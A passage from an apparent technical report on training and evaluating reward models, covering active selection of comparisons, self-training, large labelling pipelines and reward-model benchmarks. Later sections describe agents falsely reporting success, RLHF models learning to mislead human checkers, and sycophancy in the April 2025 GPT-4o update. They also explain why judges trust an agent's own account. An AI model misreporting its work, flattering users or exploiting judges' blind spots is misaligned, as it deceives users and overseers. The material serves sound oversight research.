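Earlier evidence suggested that selection could work. The 2017 experiments on Atari games and simulated control tasks also chose comparisons by ensemble variance. According to Gleave and Irving, this improved efficiency in about three quarters of the tasks, though the size of the improvement varied widely.

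The clearest reduction in labelling for a language reward model comes from mathematics. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model, which judges each step of a solution. To limit the compute an ensemble needs, they put many output layers, or heads, on one shared network. They sent a solution for labelling if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the heads' average prediction had less than 95% confidence or their predictions had a standard deviation above 0.005. A larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, supplied the labels.

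Active selection labelled half of a pool of 100,000 solutions and matched the result of labelling them all, with an F1 score of 0.673 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution. With half the budget, it beat random selection by 3.3 points. Using both the average and the spread of the heads' predictions worked better than using either alone, and performance improved with the number of heads up to about 32.

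Duan and colleagues then applied the trained model to 1,061,763 new solutions and labelled only the 563,030 it was unsure about, which reduced the number of labels needed by 47%. The final model scored 0.750. This beat other reward models of its size, but those differed in their training data and labelling methods, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of selection. A separate control provides better evidence. They trained one copy of the model on 256,000 of the selected solutions and another on 256,000 drawn from the whole pool, and the copy trained on selected solutions did consistently better.

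This result also suggests that the similarity between ensemble members, which Gleave and Irving blamed for their failure, can't be the whole explanation. The heads in this experiment shared an entire network, so they should have differed even less than separately trained models, yet their disagreement was still useful.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected responses to each prompt from 30 open models of very different ability. An ensemble estimated each response's score and how uncertain that estimate was, a selection rule picked two responses, and a large language model judged them. Older rules designed to find the best response, or the most uncertain comparison, did not significantly beat random choice for training a reward model. Those designed to find the best response were significantly worse, because they tended to pick two strong responses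 with little difference between them.

Melikidze and colleagues proposed two rules that look for a large difference in quality instead. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the widest gap that the uncertainty allows. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws plausible scores at random from the ensemble's estimates, and picks one response with a high draw and another with a low one. They used each rule to collect a dataset, trained a new reward model on it, and scored that model on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark:

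| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Reward model score |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 0.568 |
| Most uncertain pair (InfoMax) | 2 | 0.587 |
| DRTS | 2 | 0.602 |
| Judge all 30, keep the best and worst | 30 | 0.608 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 0.629 |

Differences below 0.02 are treated as noise. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 selected pairs outperformed policies trained on 60,000 random ones, with at least five sixths fewer labels. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs, or about a third fewer labels, to match the full dataset without active selection. The method also has to generate 30 responses to every prompt, so it makes sense only when labels cost much more than computing time.

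Zhao and Jun propose a rule that favours near-ties, almost the opposite of looking for large gaps. They tested it on human judgements from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, training only the last layer on top of a frozen Gemma 2 model. Over 50 runs, their rule also beat random choice, as well as four other rules, consistently giving a more accurate reward model. D-optimal design improved quickly and then stalled, while least confidence started slowly and nearly caught up. The results for best-of-8 sampling also favoured Zhao and Jun's rule, but some of the differences were within the margin of error. They don't report how many labels it would save.

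Pairs of responses can be worth labelling whether they are close in quality or far apart. A close pair shows the reward model exactly where one response becomes better than another. A pair with a large gap gives less precise information but a more reliable label, with the usual risk that the reward model will fail to detect subtle falsehoods.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Candidates | Who labelled them | What learned from the labels | Compared with random choice |
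|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Existing pairs of summaries | People | Reward model | No gain |
| Oh and colleagues | New responses from one policy | Reward models or GPT-5 | Policy | No consistent gain |
| Duan and colleagues | Solutions to mathematics problems | QwQ-32B | Reward model, step by step | About half the labels |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Responses from 30 models | A large language model | Both, separately | Far fewer for policies, about a third fewer for reward models |
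| Zhao and Jun | Existing pairs of responses | People | Last layer of a reward model | More accurate with the same number |

The benefit of choosing comparisons carefully depends partly on how varied the candidate responses are. In a pool of responses from 30 models, many comparisons are far more useful than others. Responses from one policy tend to resemble each other, so a random pair may be almost as good as a carefully selected one.

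A step in a mathematical solution is usually right or wrong, so a label normally resolves a reward model's uncertainty about it. But people often disagree about which summary is better, and much of the reward model's uncertainty then comes from that disagreement. Gleave and Irving note that this noise varied widely between their comparisons and was often large enough to hide the uncertainty that more labels could reduce. Both studies that measured a large saving used language models as judges, so a company that relies on people would probably save less.

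Selection also helps more when useful examples are uncommon. Nearly half of the million solutions that Duan and colleagues screened were ones their model already judged with confidence, so nearly half the labels in a random sample would have gone to them. When almost every example is useful, selection has little advantage over random sampling.

Data that is good for training a policy may be bad for training a reward model. Melikidze and colleagues tested a rule that always pairs a response from a large Qwen model with one from a very small Qwen model and assumes that the large model's response is better. This rule produced the best policy under DPO of all those they tested, but its reward model scored 0.390, far below the 0.568 from random pairs. They attribute the low score to a lack of variety. Savings measured only on policies are therefore weak evidence for anyone building an overseer.

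### Rare faults and confident mistakes

Random sampling works badly when the fault is rare. Suppose that 50 of the company's 50,000 summaries reverse who owes money to whom. A random sample of 1,000 would contain one of these on average and would have a 36% chance of containing none. Suppose the company also has a rough classifier for this fault, and 40 of the 50 faulty summaries are among the 5,000 it ranks as most likely to have it. If people judge 1,000 chosen at random from those 5,000, they should find about eight.

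OpenAI's content moderation system is an early example of this approach. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov et al., 2022) describes how the researchers used active learning to collect examples of rare kinds of harmful text. They had defined the categories in advance, so they knew what to look for. The company could do the same with reversed debts by having people write a few dozen false summaries, training a classifier on them and using it to search the pool.

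Choosing the pairs that the reward model is least sure about doesn't work for a fault that nobody has thought of and that the reward model is confident about. Suppose people have judged 1,000 summaries, none of which reverses who owes money to whom, and the reward model has learned to favour fluent text with correct dates. Given a correct summary and a more fluent one that reverses the debt, the four members of an ensemble might predict a 97%, 98%, 98% and 99% chance that people will prefer the false one. The average is far from 50%, the variance is close to zero and the expected information gain is 0.002 bits, so least confidence, ensemble variance and information gain would all put this pair near the bottom of the list. People would never judge the pair, so the reward model would never be trained on the label that could correct it, even after more rounds of active learning.

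All three rules depend on the model's own predictions, and models trained on the same labels tend to have the same gaps. A diversity rule could find the pair if the pair looked unlike those already judged, but a summary that swaps two names looks almost exactly like a correct one.

Muldrew and colleagues look for confident mistakes by choosing pairs with a large predicted gap, so that labels can correct the predictions that turn out to be wrong. This is efficient early in training, when many confident predictions are wrong. Later, if 98% of them are right, the labels for those pairs only confirm what the model already predicts.

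An independent check is a better guide to which outputs people should judge than the reward model's own uncertainty. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) selected mathematical solutions that a reward model rated highly but whose final answer was wrong. The answer key exposed confident mistakes that the reward model's uncertainty would have missed, and the paper estimated that selecting solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient. Forum summaries have no answer key, so the company could instead have people judge the summaries on which the reward model disagrees with a fact-checking model built on different data. The two models might still share some mistakes.

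People should therefore always label some summaries chosen at random. Random sampling gives every summary the same chance of being judged, including those the reward model scores with high confidence, so it can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for. It is also the simplest way to measure the reward model's accuracy. Actively selected examples are unusually hard or have unusually large gaps, so accuracy on them can differ greatly from accuracy on the whole pool.

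With a budget of 1,000 labels, the company might use 200 random ones to train the first model, keep another 200 random ones for testing, and choose the remaining 600 actively. It would then notice if active selection was making the reward model worse on ordinary summaries, but it could still miss rare faults. If none of the 200 test summaries contains a reversed debt, the company can be 95% confident that the fault affects fewer than about 1.5% of its summaries, or up to nearly 750 summaries.

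## Learning from outputs nobody has judged

Most of the company's 50,000 summaries will remain unjudged, however carefully it allocates its 1,000 judgements. Self-training is a common way to use these summaries. The reward model predicts which of two unjudged summaries people would prefer, and developers train on that prediction, called a pseudo-label, as if a person had made it. Pseudo-labels need no further human judgements and can raise benchmark accuracy a great deal. But they can also make a reward model more confident about outputs that nobody has checked, which is a problem if developers rely on its uncertainty as a warning.

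### The loop

For the company's summaries, self-training would go like this:

1. Developers train a reward model on the pairs that people have judged.
2. They run it on unjudged pairs. The predicted winner of each pair becomes its pseudo-label.
3. They keep a pair only if the predicted preference reaches a threshold, such as 80%.
4. They train a new model on the human labels and the pseudo-labels they kept.
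5. They return to step 2 and use the new model to label the whole pool again.

He, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* that the threshold is needed because a model trained on all of its own predictions would end up performing as it did before. Training only on confident predictions can improve the model. For example, if people have judged many outputs about rent disputes, the reward model may also be confident about outputs on deposit disputes. Training on those predictions may then raise its confidence about other disputes between flatmates enough to pass the threshold in the next round.

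*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) used an earlier version of this method in robotics. It trained reward models to compare short clips of simulated robots and kept only pseudo-labels with a confidence above 99% or 99.9%. It also trimmed the clips at random, assuming that a slightly shorter clip would get the same judgement. With a few hundred comparisons, the method succeeded nearly 100% of the time on one complex manipulation task, against about 50% without the pseudo-labels and trimming. A program that knew the true reward supplied the comparisons, so they had none of the disagreement found among human judges.

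### What self-training gains

He and colleagues tried the loop on text. They took 700,000 labelled pairs from eight public datasets, hid most of the labels, and trained two general-purpose language models, Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B, on the remainder. A third model, PairRM, was already a reward model, so they gave it only unlabelled pairs from another dataset. The scores below are accuracies on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better of two responses:

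| | Gemma-2B | Llama3-8B | PairRM (0.4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pairs used | 175,000 (a quarter) | 43,750 (a sixteenth) | None |
| Before self-training | 52.4% | 68.8% | 58.0% |
| After round 1 | 55.3% | 79.0% | 68.7% |
| After round 2 | 62.2% | 82.8% | 69.0% |
| After round 3 | 62.5% | 84.2% | 70.1% |
| Trained on all the labels | 65.8% | 86.2% | – |

These are large gains. A Llama model trained on a quarter of the labels, without self-training, scored 83.7%, so three rounds of self-training improved Llama about as much as quadrupling its labels. By the third round, pseudo-labels made up 88% of the self-trained model's training examples.

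PairRM got worse on Chat Hard, a part of the benchmark that tends to favour simpler responses, though this isn't visible in its average. Its accuracy there fell from 53.3% to 43.0%, which is worse than chance. Gemma also did badly on Chat Hard, and He and colleagues attribute this to a conflict with the ordinary chat questions, which favour longer responses. But Gemma's accuracy fell while it was learning from real labels, and stayed low even when it had all of them. PairRM had no new labels, so its own predictions probably strengthened an existing preference for length. Self-training doesn't always have this effect, since Llama's accuracy on the same questions rose from 40.8% to 59.2%.

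### Precautions in PerSPL

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses self-training to build reward models for individual users, using 9 to 150 comparisons from each. Its unlabelled pool contains single responses instead of pairs, so the method has to classify each response as good or not from its score alone. Using the same cut-off for every prompt is unreliable, because adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss.

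Xu and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the loss, equal to the square of the pair's average score. This pulls the midpoint of each pair towards zero, so scores of 101 and 100 would move towards 0.5 and −0.5. Training on unlabelled responses lowered accuracy for users in the training set by 2.9 to 6.5 percentage points without the penalty, but raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with the penalty. The penalty doesn't produce an absolute standard of quality, because it also centres the scores of two bad responses on zero.

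PerSPL takes two other precautions. After each pass through the data, it fits a curve for each user that converts a score into the probability that the user would prefer the response. It fits this curve only to the user's own comparisons. If it also used pseudo-labels, it would be checking the model's predictions against other predictions by the same model. These would nearly always agree, so confidence would rise and more pseudo-labels would pass the threshold, whether or not they were correct. The probabilities are still somewhat overconfident, because the same comparisons also train the reward model, which probably separates them better than it would new ones.

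The other precaution is to start each round with fresh random weights. PerSPL trains only a small output layer on top of a frozen reward model, so this takes little compute. If training continued from the old weights, a wrong pseudo-label from the first round could keep influencing the model after a later round had dropped it. Restarting removes that influence, but the old model also chose the new pseudo-labels, so its mistakes can still carry over through them. He et al. also restarted every round from the original model, mainly to avoid overfitting.

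PerSPL had the highest average accuracy of the eight methods compared on four benchmarks, usually by a point or two at most. Xu and colleagues didn't test it without either of these two precautions, so it's unclear how much each contributes.

### How mistakes reach the next round

Suppose the company has 10,000 unlabelled pairs and 4,000 pass the threshold. If the pseudo-labels are 95% accurate, 200 are wrong. If the forum has changed since people made their judgements, accuracy on the new posts might be 80%, and if 4,000 pairs still pass, 800 pseudo-labels are wrong. The next model trains on these 4,000 pairs plus the 1,000 human-labelled ones, so the share of its training examples with a wrong pseudo-label rises from 4% to 16%.

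The reward model's labelling mistakes do more harm than the same number of random mistakes by human judges. If the reward model favours fluent summaries that reverse who owes money to whom, many of its labels will be wrong in the same way. The next model trained on those labels learns the same preference and predicts the same labels with more confidence, so the mislabelled pairs pass the confidence threshold again.

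*CaliMatch* (2025), which presents a method for keeping unfamiliar examples out of self-training, gives a guarantee for the accuracy of accepted pseudo-labels. If the threshold is τ and the calibration error (the gap between confidence and actual accuracy) is at most η, their accuracy is at least τ − η. With a threshold of 90% and an error of 2 points, at least 88% are right. If the error grows to 15 points, the guarantee falls to 75%. The company can estimate η for summaries like those people have judged, but it would need more human labels to do so for the new posts.

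Checking a random sample takes fairly little work. If people judged 100 of the 4,000 accepted pairs, they would find about 5 wrong labels in the first case and 20 in the second. A sample of this size could still miss a problem that affects only a small group of pairs. If only 80 of the accepted pairs were in German, the sample would contain about two of them, so the company should sample such groups separately.

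### Whether self-training hides uncertainty

The confidence threshold keeps the pairs that are already easy for the reward model. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this can overrepresent easy kinds of response, and that they didn't measure the pseudo-labels' accuracy for different groups. The filter also made little difference in their experiments. Lowering the threshold to 50%, which accepts nearly every pair, reduced accuracy on one benchmark by only 0.19 points.

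Training then increases the model's confidence in the predictions that passed. A prediction of 85% becomes a label that marks the preference as certain, so the loss keeps shrinking as the prediction moves towards 100%. Park and colleagues describe this effect as intended, because pushing the model towards confident predictions on unlabelled data often improves accuracy.

An ensemble could lose its warning signal in the same way. Suppose four reward models predict a 70%, 85%, 90% and 95% chance that people will prefer the first of two German summaries. The average is 85%, so the pair passes a threshold of 80%. If all four train on the resulting pseudo-label, they might next predict 97%, 98%, 98% and 99%. Nobody would have judged a German summary, but the disagreement that could have revealed this would be almost gone.

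Pseudo-labels also cause problems for an alarm that measures how far an output is from the training data. Once pseudo-labelled German summaries are in the training set, other German summaries look familiar. The company should therefore measure distance only from summaries that people have judged.

No published experiment appears to measure how well a reward model detects unfamiliar outputs before and after self-training. The closest evidence is about calibration and comes mostly from other kinds of classifier. *Do not trust what you trust* (2024) reports that training on pseudo-labels made classifiers more accurate but worse calibrated than a baseline trained on a few labelled examples. *Self Training with Ensemble of Teacher Models* (2021) found that calibration error grew with every round of self-training, and that an ensemble had a lower error than its individual members. *On the Importance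 of Calibration in Semi-supervised Learning* (2022) warns that a model can easily become overconfident when it is trained on its own predictions.

He and colleagues found the opposite for Gemma-2B, whose calibration improved over three rounds. Before self-training, Gemma was underconfident, with most of its predictions near 50%. This may explain the improvement, because pushing them towards 0% or 100% brought them closer to its actual accuracy. A reward model that was already well calibrated might become overconfident. He and colleagues also measured calibration on familiar data, and good calibration on English summaries doesn't show that the model would be less confident about German ones. Self-training can probably improve a reward model's accuracy while making its uncertainty less useful for detecting unfamiliar outputs, but this remains untested.

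The company could run the missing test itself. It would train one reward model on its judged English pairs and another by self-training on the whole pool, including the German summaries. It would then measure how often each model's alarm gives a random German summary a higher unfamiliarity score than a random English one. Repeating the test without German in the pool would show whether any drop in detection comes from higher confidence in general or from training on German.

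### Letting people label the uncertain pairs

SURF combined self-training with active learning. The simulated teacher judged the clips on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most, while the reward model labelled the ones it was confident about. The company could have people judge the 600 most uncertain of its 10,000 pairs and use pseudo-labels for the 4,000 that pass the threshold, leaving 5,400 unused until a later round.

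Combining active learning with self-training handles confident mistakes worse than active learning alone. When a reward model strongly prefers a summary that reverses who owes whom, active learning doesn't send the pair to people, and self-training then adds it to the training set with the wrong label. Only the random check described above would bring the pair to anyone's attention.

A pool of unjudged outputs may also contain many that are unlike anything people have judged. Xu and colleagues tested this by changing which language models had written the unlabelled responses. Their labels came from simulated users, and they deliberately reversed 20% of them to leave room for improvement. Training on these labels alone gave an accuracy of 81.5%. Adding unlabelled responses from familiar language models raised accuracy by 3.2 points, while adding responses from just two unfamiliar ones raised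 it by only 0.7 points. Responses from different language models to the same kind of question are only slightly out-of-distribution, so this is weak evidence about a pool with other languages or deliberately misleading text.

Image classification offers an analogy for a more mixed pool. In *Training Ensembles with Inliers and Outliers for Semi-supervised Active Learning*, Stojnić, Laskar and Tolias trained classifiers to recognise 25 breeds of dog. Outliers, which were pictures from 700 other categories, made up between 0% and 90% of the unlabelled pool. In each round, the annotator labelled 500 images, marking any outliers. The classifiers learned "outlier" as a 26th category, so they could also assign it as a pseudo-label.

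This worked well even when the pool contained many outliers. After ten rounds of labelling, accuracy on the dog breeds was 72.2% with no outliers, 73.1% when outliers were half the pool and 65.2% when they were 90%. When they were 80%, accuracy fell sharply unless the classifiers trained on outliers as a separate category. Stojnić and colleagues also chose images by the disagreement within an ensemble, which worked slightly better after training on pseudo-labels than before. This is some evidence that self-training doesn't necessarily destroy the information in an ensemble's disagreement, at least when outliers have their own label.

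The company could do the equivalent by letting people mark a summary as outside the reward model's scope, and training a separate output to recognise such summaries before they receive pseudo-labels. But unlike a picture of a teapot, which has no correct dog breed, one German summary can be better than another. Marking German summaries as outliers would keep bad pseudo-labels out of training, but it wouldn't teach the reward model to judge German. The new output would also learn to recognise only the kinds of outlier that people had already marked, so it could miss new kinds.

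### A pipeline with 40 million pairs

Large projects now combine people, language models and reward models in one labelling process. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. Nearly all the pairs already had labels of uncertain quality, so the main task was to decide which labels to trust.

The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. People checked a small set using search engines and language models, but had to make the final judgement themselves. Liu and colleagues tested the current reward model on this set, then retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked pool for each human-checked pair. If the reward model had picked the wrong response, they retrieved eight. If it had picked the right one with probability p, they retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which gives four pairs for a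 probability of 60% and one for 95%. A group of language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-checked examples as a guide.

This avoids one weakness of choosing pairs by uncertainty alone. When a human judgement exposes a confident mistake, that mistake leads to the maximum number of new labels. The method still needs a human judgement of at least one example of the fault.

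The second stage filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without people. A pair could stay without further checking if the best reward model from the first stage gave its existing label a probability above 50%. Language models judged the others. Liu and colleagues also trained a separate reward model only on human-checked pairs and used its agreement with the existing labels as another filter. This is a useful safeguard because the second model hasn't learned from machine-made labels. But the 50% threshold is lenient, and a pair passes easily if the original label and the first reward model share a bias.

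The best model trained on the 26 million pairs had 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8% across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the strongest earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. The amount of data can't explain this improvement by itself, because adding 12 million unfiltered pairs in an earlier version of the project did not improve the starting model.

Human work made the largest difference. In tests on the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. The instructions and tools mattered too:

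| What the human judges had | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 0.4 points |
| Also a description of the task and what to look for | 1.1 points |
| Also search engines, language models and a full checking procedure | 3.2 points |

Liu and colleagues tested these choices only in the first round, because repeating the whole process would have taken too long. The results suggest that a company with a small budget might gain more from 500 carefully checked judgements than from 1,000 quick ones, although the experiment didn't compare equal amounts of human time.

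They also recovered some of the 14 million discarded pairs by swapping the preferred and rejected responses. This raised the average from 85.8% to 88.6%, so many of the original labels were probably wrong. But these benchmarks mainly test whether a reward model ranks responses correctly. Keeping or reversing labels according to agreement between models could also remove some of the disputed cases from which a reward model might learn to be uncertain.

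## Problems a reward model can and cannot detect

A reward model with a high average score on a benchmark may still catch some kinds of fault almost every time and miss others almost every time. Which faults it catches depends largely on what the labellers could see. The model can learn to penalise a fault that they noticed and marked down, but if they missed the fault, they will have labelled the faulty response as a good one.

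| What labellers can see | In a forum summary | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Visible at a glance | It insults the poster or is gibberish | A response that ignores the question |
| Visible with effort | It claims that the flatmate has already paid | A wrong step in a proof, a bug in code |
| Hidden | It misstates a tenancy law that the labeller doesn't know | An agent that reports saving a file it never saved |
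| Visible only across many outputs | It takes the poster's side slightly too often | A recurring phrase, a slow drift in tone |

The boundaries depend on the labellers and how much time they have. Someone who reads the whole post can easily find the false claim about the rent, but someone who reads only the summary will not see it.

### What reward model benchmarks measure

*RewardBench* (2024) set the usual test format, in which a reward model picks the better of two responses, so random guessing scores 50%. Its items cover chat, reasoning and safety. The benchmark soon became a poor guide to the strongest reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among these, higher scores correlated with worse policies after training.

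*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the original RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. In most categories the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark.

The highest average in the paper, 84.1%, belongs to an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, from the project that filtered 40 million pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model prompted to act as a judge, averaged 79.5%. Their accuracy by category was:

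| Fault in the wrong responses | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| They stray from the question | 98.4% | 80.5% |
| They mishandle a harmful request | 96.7% | 88.1% |
| They contain factual errors | 84.6% | 75.5% |
| They get the mathematics wrong | 77.6% | 89.8% |
| They break a precise instruction | 66.3% | 61.9% |

These benchmark scores predict well how a reward model will perform in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each test question, and the correlation between benchmark score and result was 0.87. The scores are much worse at predicting how good a policy will be after training with the reward model. Reward models that scored from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good policies, and some of the top scorers barely helped in training because they were built on a different language model from the policy.

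Both benchmarks compare only responses to the same prompt, so neither shows whether a reward model could monitor outputs using a single pass mark for all prompts.

### Faults that labellers see at a glance

Skywork-Reward-V2 picks the on-topic response 98.4% of the time and the right response to a harmful request 96.7% of the time. In short chat exchanges, a small reward model detects off-topic responses and mishandled harmful requests very well.

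Ignored instructions are harder to detect. In the RewardBench 2 category that includes instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", even Claude Opus 4, a frontier model in 2025, chose correctly only 41.9% of the time. A labeller would have to check every word, so many violations probably go unnoticed in ordinary preference data. A few lines of code can check this kind of rule perfectly, so the company should use code instead of the reward model to check a word limit.

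Detection of harmful behaviour also gets much worse when the output is a long record of an agent's actions. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, introduced Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of transcripts in which an agent uses software tools to carry out a request. A panel of language models chose the better transcript in each pair, and people audited 291 of the pairs. In the safety category, the better agent refuses a harmful request properly, and the worse one might comply, or refuse only after making some progress towards the harm. Four reward models appear in both benchmarks:

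| Reward model | Safety, RewardBench 2 (guessing gets 25%) | Safety, Plan-RewardBench (guessing gets 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 96.7% | 53.9% |
| INF-ORM, Llama 70B | 96.4% | 58.5% |
| QRM, Gemma 27B | 95.8% | 54.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen 8B | 94.0% | 56.9% |

The Plan-RewardBench category has only 51 pairs, so the margin of error is about 14 points and none of these four results is distinguishable from guessing. GPT-5 got 84.8% on the same pairs, so they contain the information needed to judge them. The pairs are subtler as well as longer, and the comparison can't separate the effects of subtlety and length. But Wang, Hu and colleagues found that evaluators often failed to penalise a violation at the end of a long series of harmless, successful turns. Some also preferred an agent that said it lacked the tools to one that refused on principle.

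### Faults that take effort to find

The best reward model in the table above picks the wrong response about 15% of the time when tested on factual errors. The true rate may be higher, because Malik and colleagues labelled a response accurate or inaccurate only when two language models agreed. Subtle errors that fooled both models would have entered the benchmark as correct answers.

Mathematical proofs are even harder for reward models to judge. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) explains that one wrong statement can make a whole proof unsound while every later step is valid on its own, with no surface sign of the error. Process reward models are the natural tool for finding such errors, and they looked fairly strong on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step.

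*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise on much harder material. Frontier language models answered recent, open-ended problems, and people spent more than 500 hours marking the steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model with a leading score of 78.3 on ProcessBench, scored 37.3 at the same task on Hard2Verify. A developer who had seen only the ProcessBench score would have expected a fairly reliable checker. Across the 29 models tested, most open ones did worse than the closed ones.

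An agent's plan also takes effort to check. Over all its categories, Plan-RewardBench puts the best prompted judge (Qwen-Plus) at 70.0% and the best scalar reward model (INF-ORM) at 69.2%. Accuracy held up on transcripts of under about 4,000 tokens (a token is roughly a short word or part of one). Beyond 32,000 tokens, several evaluators did worse than chance. The mistakes had patterns:

- If the user changed the request partway through, weak judges often rewarded the agent for completing the original one.
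- Judges often preferred an agent that made unnecessary tool calls to one that answered directly.
- They tended to reward an agent for retrying after an error, even when it repeated the call that had just failed.

Scalar reward models did comparatively well at judging recovery from errors, probably because error messages are explicit in the transcript. The best scored 75.4%. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) tests smaller units, individual tool calls. A process reward model receives the history up to one decision and must choose between a correct and an incorrect call. This should help developers find where in a transcript the model misjudges.

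### Faults hidden from the labellers

Some agents report success when they have failed. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026) measured how often judges accept these false reports. Its dataset contains 1,019 runs in which agents operated websites, phones and desktop computers through screenshots, mouse clicks and sometimes typed commands. Three people labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The labelling took about 800 hours. The study tested 27 models as judges. Nearly all were general-purpose models prompted for a verdict, so the results are less informative about scalar reward models.

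The best, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time. On the 284 hardest runs, mostly ones that had divided the human annotators, it was right 69.7% of the time. About 70% of those runs were failures, so a judge that always answered "fail" would have scored the same. Unlike that imaginary judge, Claude Opus 4.8 did recognise most of the successes:

| Judge | Accuracy, all runs | Hard successes accepted | Hard failures caught |
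|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 90.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 98.8% | 1.5% |

In two thirds of all errors, the judges accepted an unfinished task as complete. To find out why, Sun and colleagues changed the judges' input. Selecting different screenshots altered 5–7% of verdicts, no more than running the same judge twice with some randomness. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions altered 22.7%. The judges rely mainly on the agent's own account, so a confident closing claim of success can mislead them even when the screenshots contradict it.

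Combining judges helped little, because they tend to make the same mistakes. A majority vote of the top three was about one point better than the best judge alone. Sun and colleagues also report that for 99% of runs, at least one judge in the pool was right. This is less encouraging than it sounds, because two judges would together reach 100% if one passed every run and the other failed every run.

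In these runs, a patient reader could usually find the evidence of failure. But if an agent took a harmful action outside the recorded transcript, no judge could detect it, and training a reward model would not help because the action would be missing from its input.

A persuasive falsehood can also fool people who lack the time or knowledge to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to check a language model's answers to questions about long passages and its solutions to programming problems. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model convinced them more often but was not correct more often. The rate at which they accepted wrong work rose by 24.1% for the passages and 18.3% for the programs. A reward model trained on their labels would have learned to give high scores to the same wrong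 work.

A detector for unfamiliar outputs might not catch a fluent summary that gets tenancy law wrong, because the summary looks like ones that people have already approved.

### How labellers' errors reach the score

Random mistakes by labellers do little damage. Suppose hurried labellers compare a correct but plain summary with a fluent false one, and choose the correct one 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted preference for the correct summary is also 60%, which means it scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the false one. A reward model that learned this gap would rank the correct summary higher every time, even though the labellers were wrong 40% of the time.

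If fluency persuades labellers to choose the false summary 60% of the time, the same calculation gives a gap of 0.41 in favour of the false summary, and the reward model would score it higher every time. More labels from the same people would only make the estimate of that gap more precise, and the models in an ensemble trained on those labels would all make the same error. A reward model can therefore average out its labellers' careless mistakes, but it reproduces any bias they share.

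Reward models are commonly biased toward longer responses, which can look more thorough, and self-training probably made this bias worse in PairRM. The preference for unnecessary tool calls in Plan-RewardBench seems to be the equivalent for agents, where reward models treat effort as a sign of helpfulness. Developers can test for such biases by holding features like length constant. Wang, Hu and colleagues included rejected transcripts that matched the preferred ones in length and format, and the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models detect small changes in content regardless of differences in style.

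The effect of a confident tone is harder to isolate, because confident responses are often better. But the false reports of success in OSReward and the persuasive answers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues both suggest that judges give confident claims too much credit.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people and reward models both sometimes preferred a convincingly written response that agreed with the user's mistake to a correct one. A model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong is called sycophancy, and in 2025 it caused a well-documented failure in a widely used product.

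### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

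The weights of the signals are not public, but invented numbers can illustrate the effect. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.3 lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 0.5 higher on the thumbs-up signal. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and the thumbs-up signal 10%, the flattering reply scores 0.22 lower overall. If the weights are 60% and 40%, it scores 0.02 higher, and training starts to favour flattery even though the scores on each signal have not changed.

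Before release, the update's scores on fixed test sets looked fine, including those for behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy for some time, but its release process had no test for it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the test results over their impressions and released the update.

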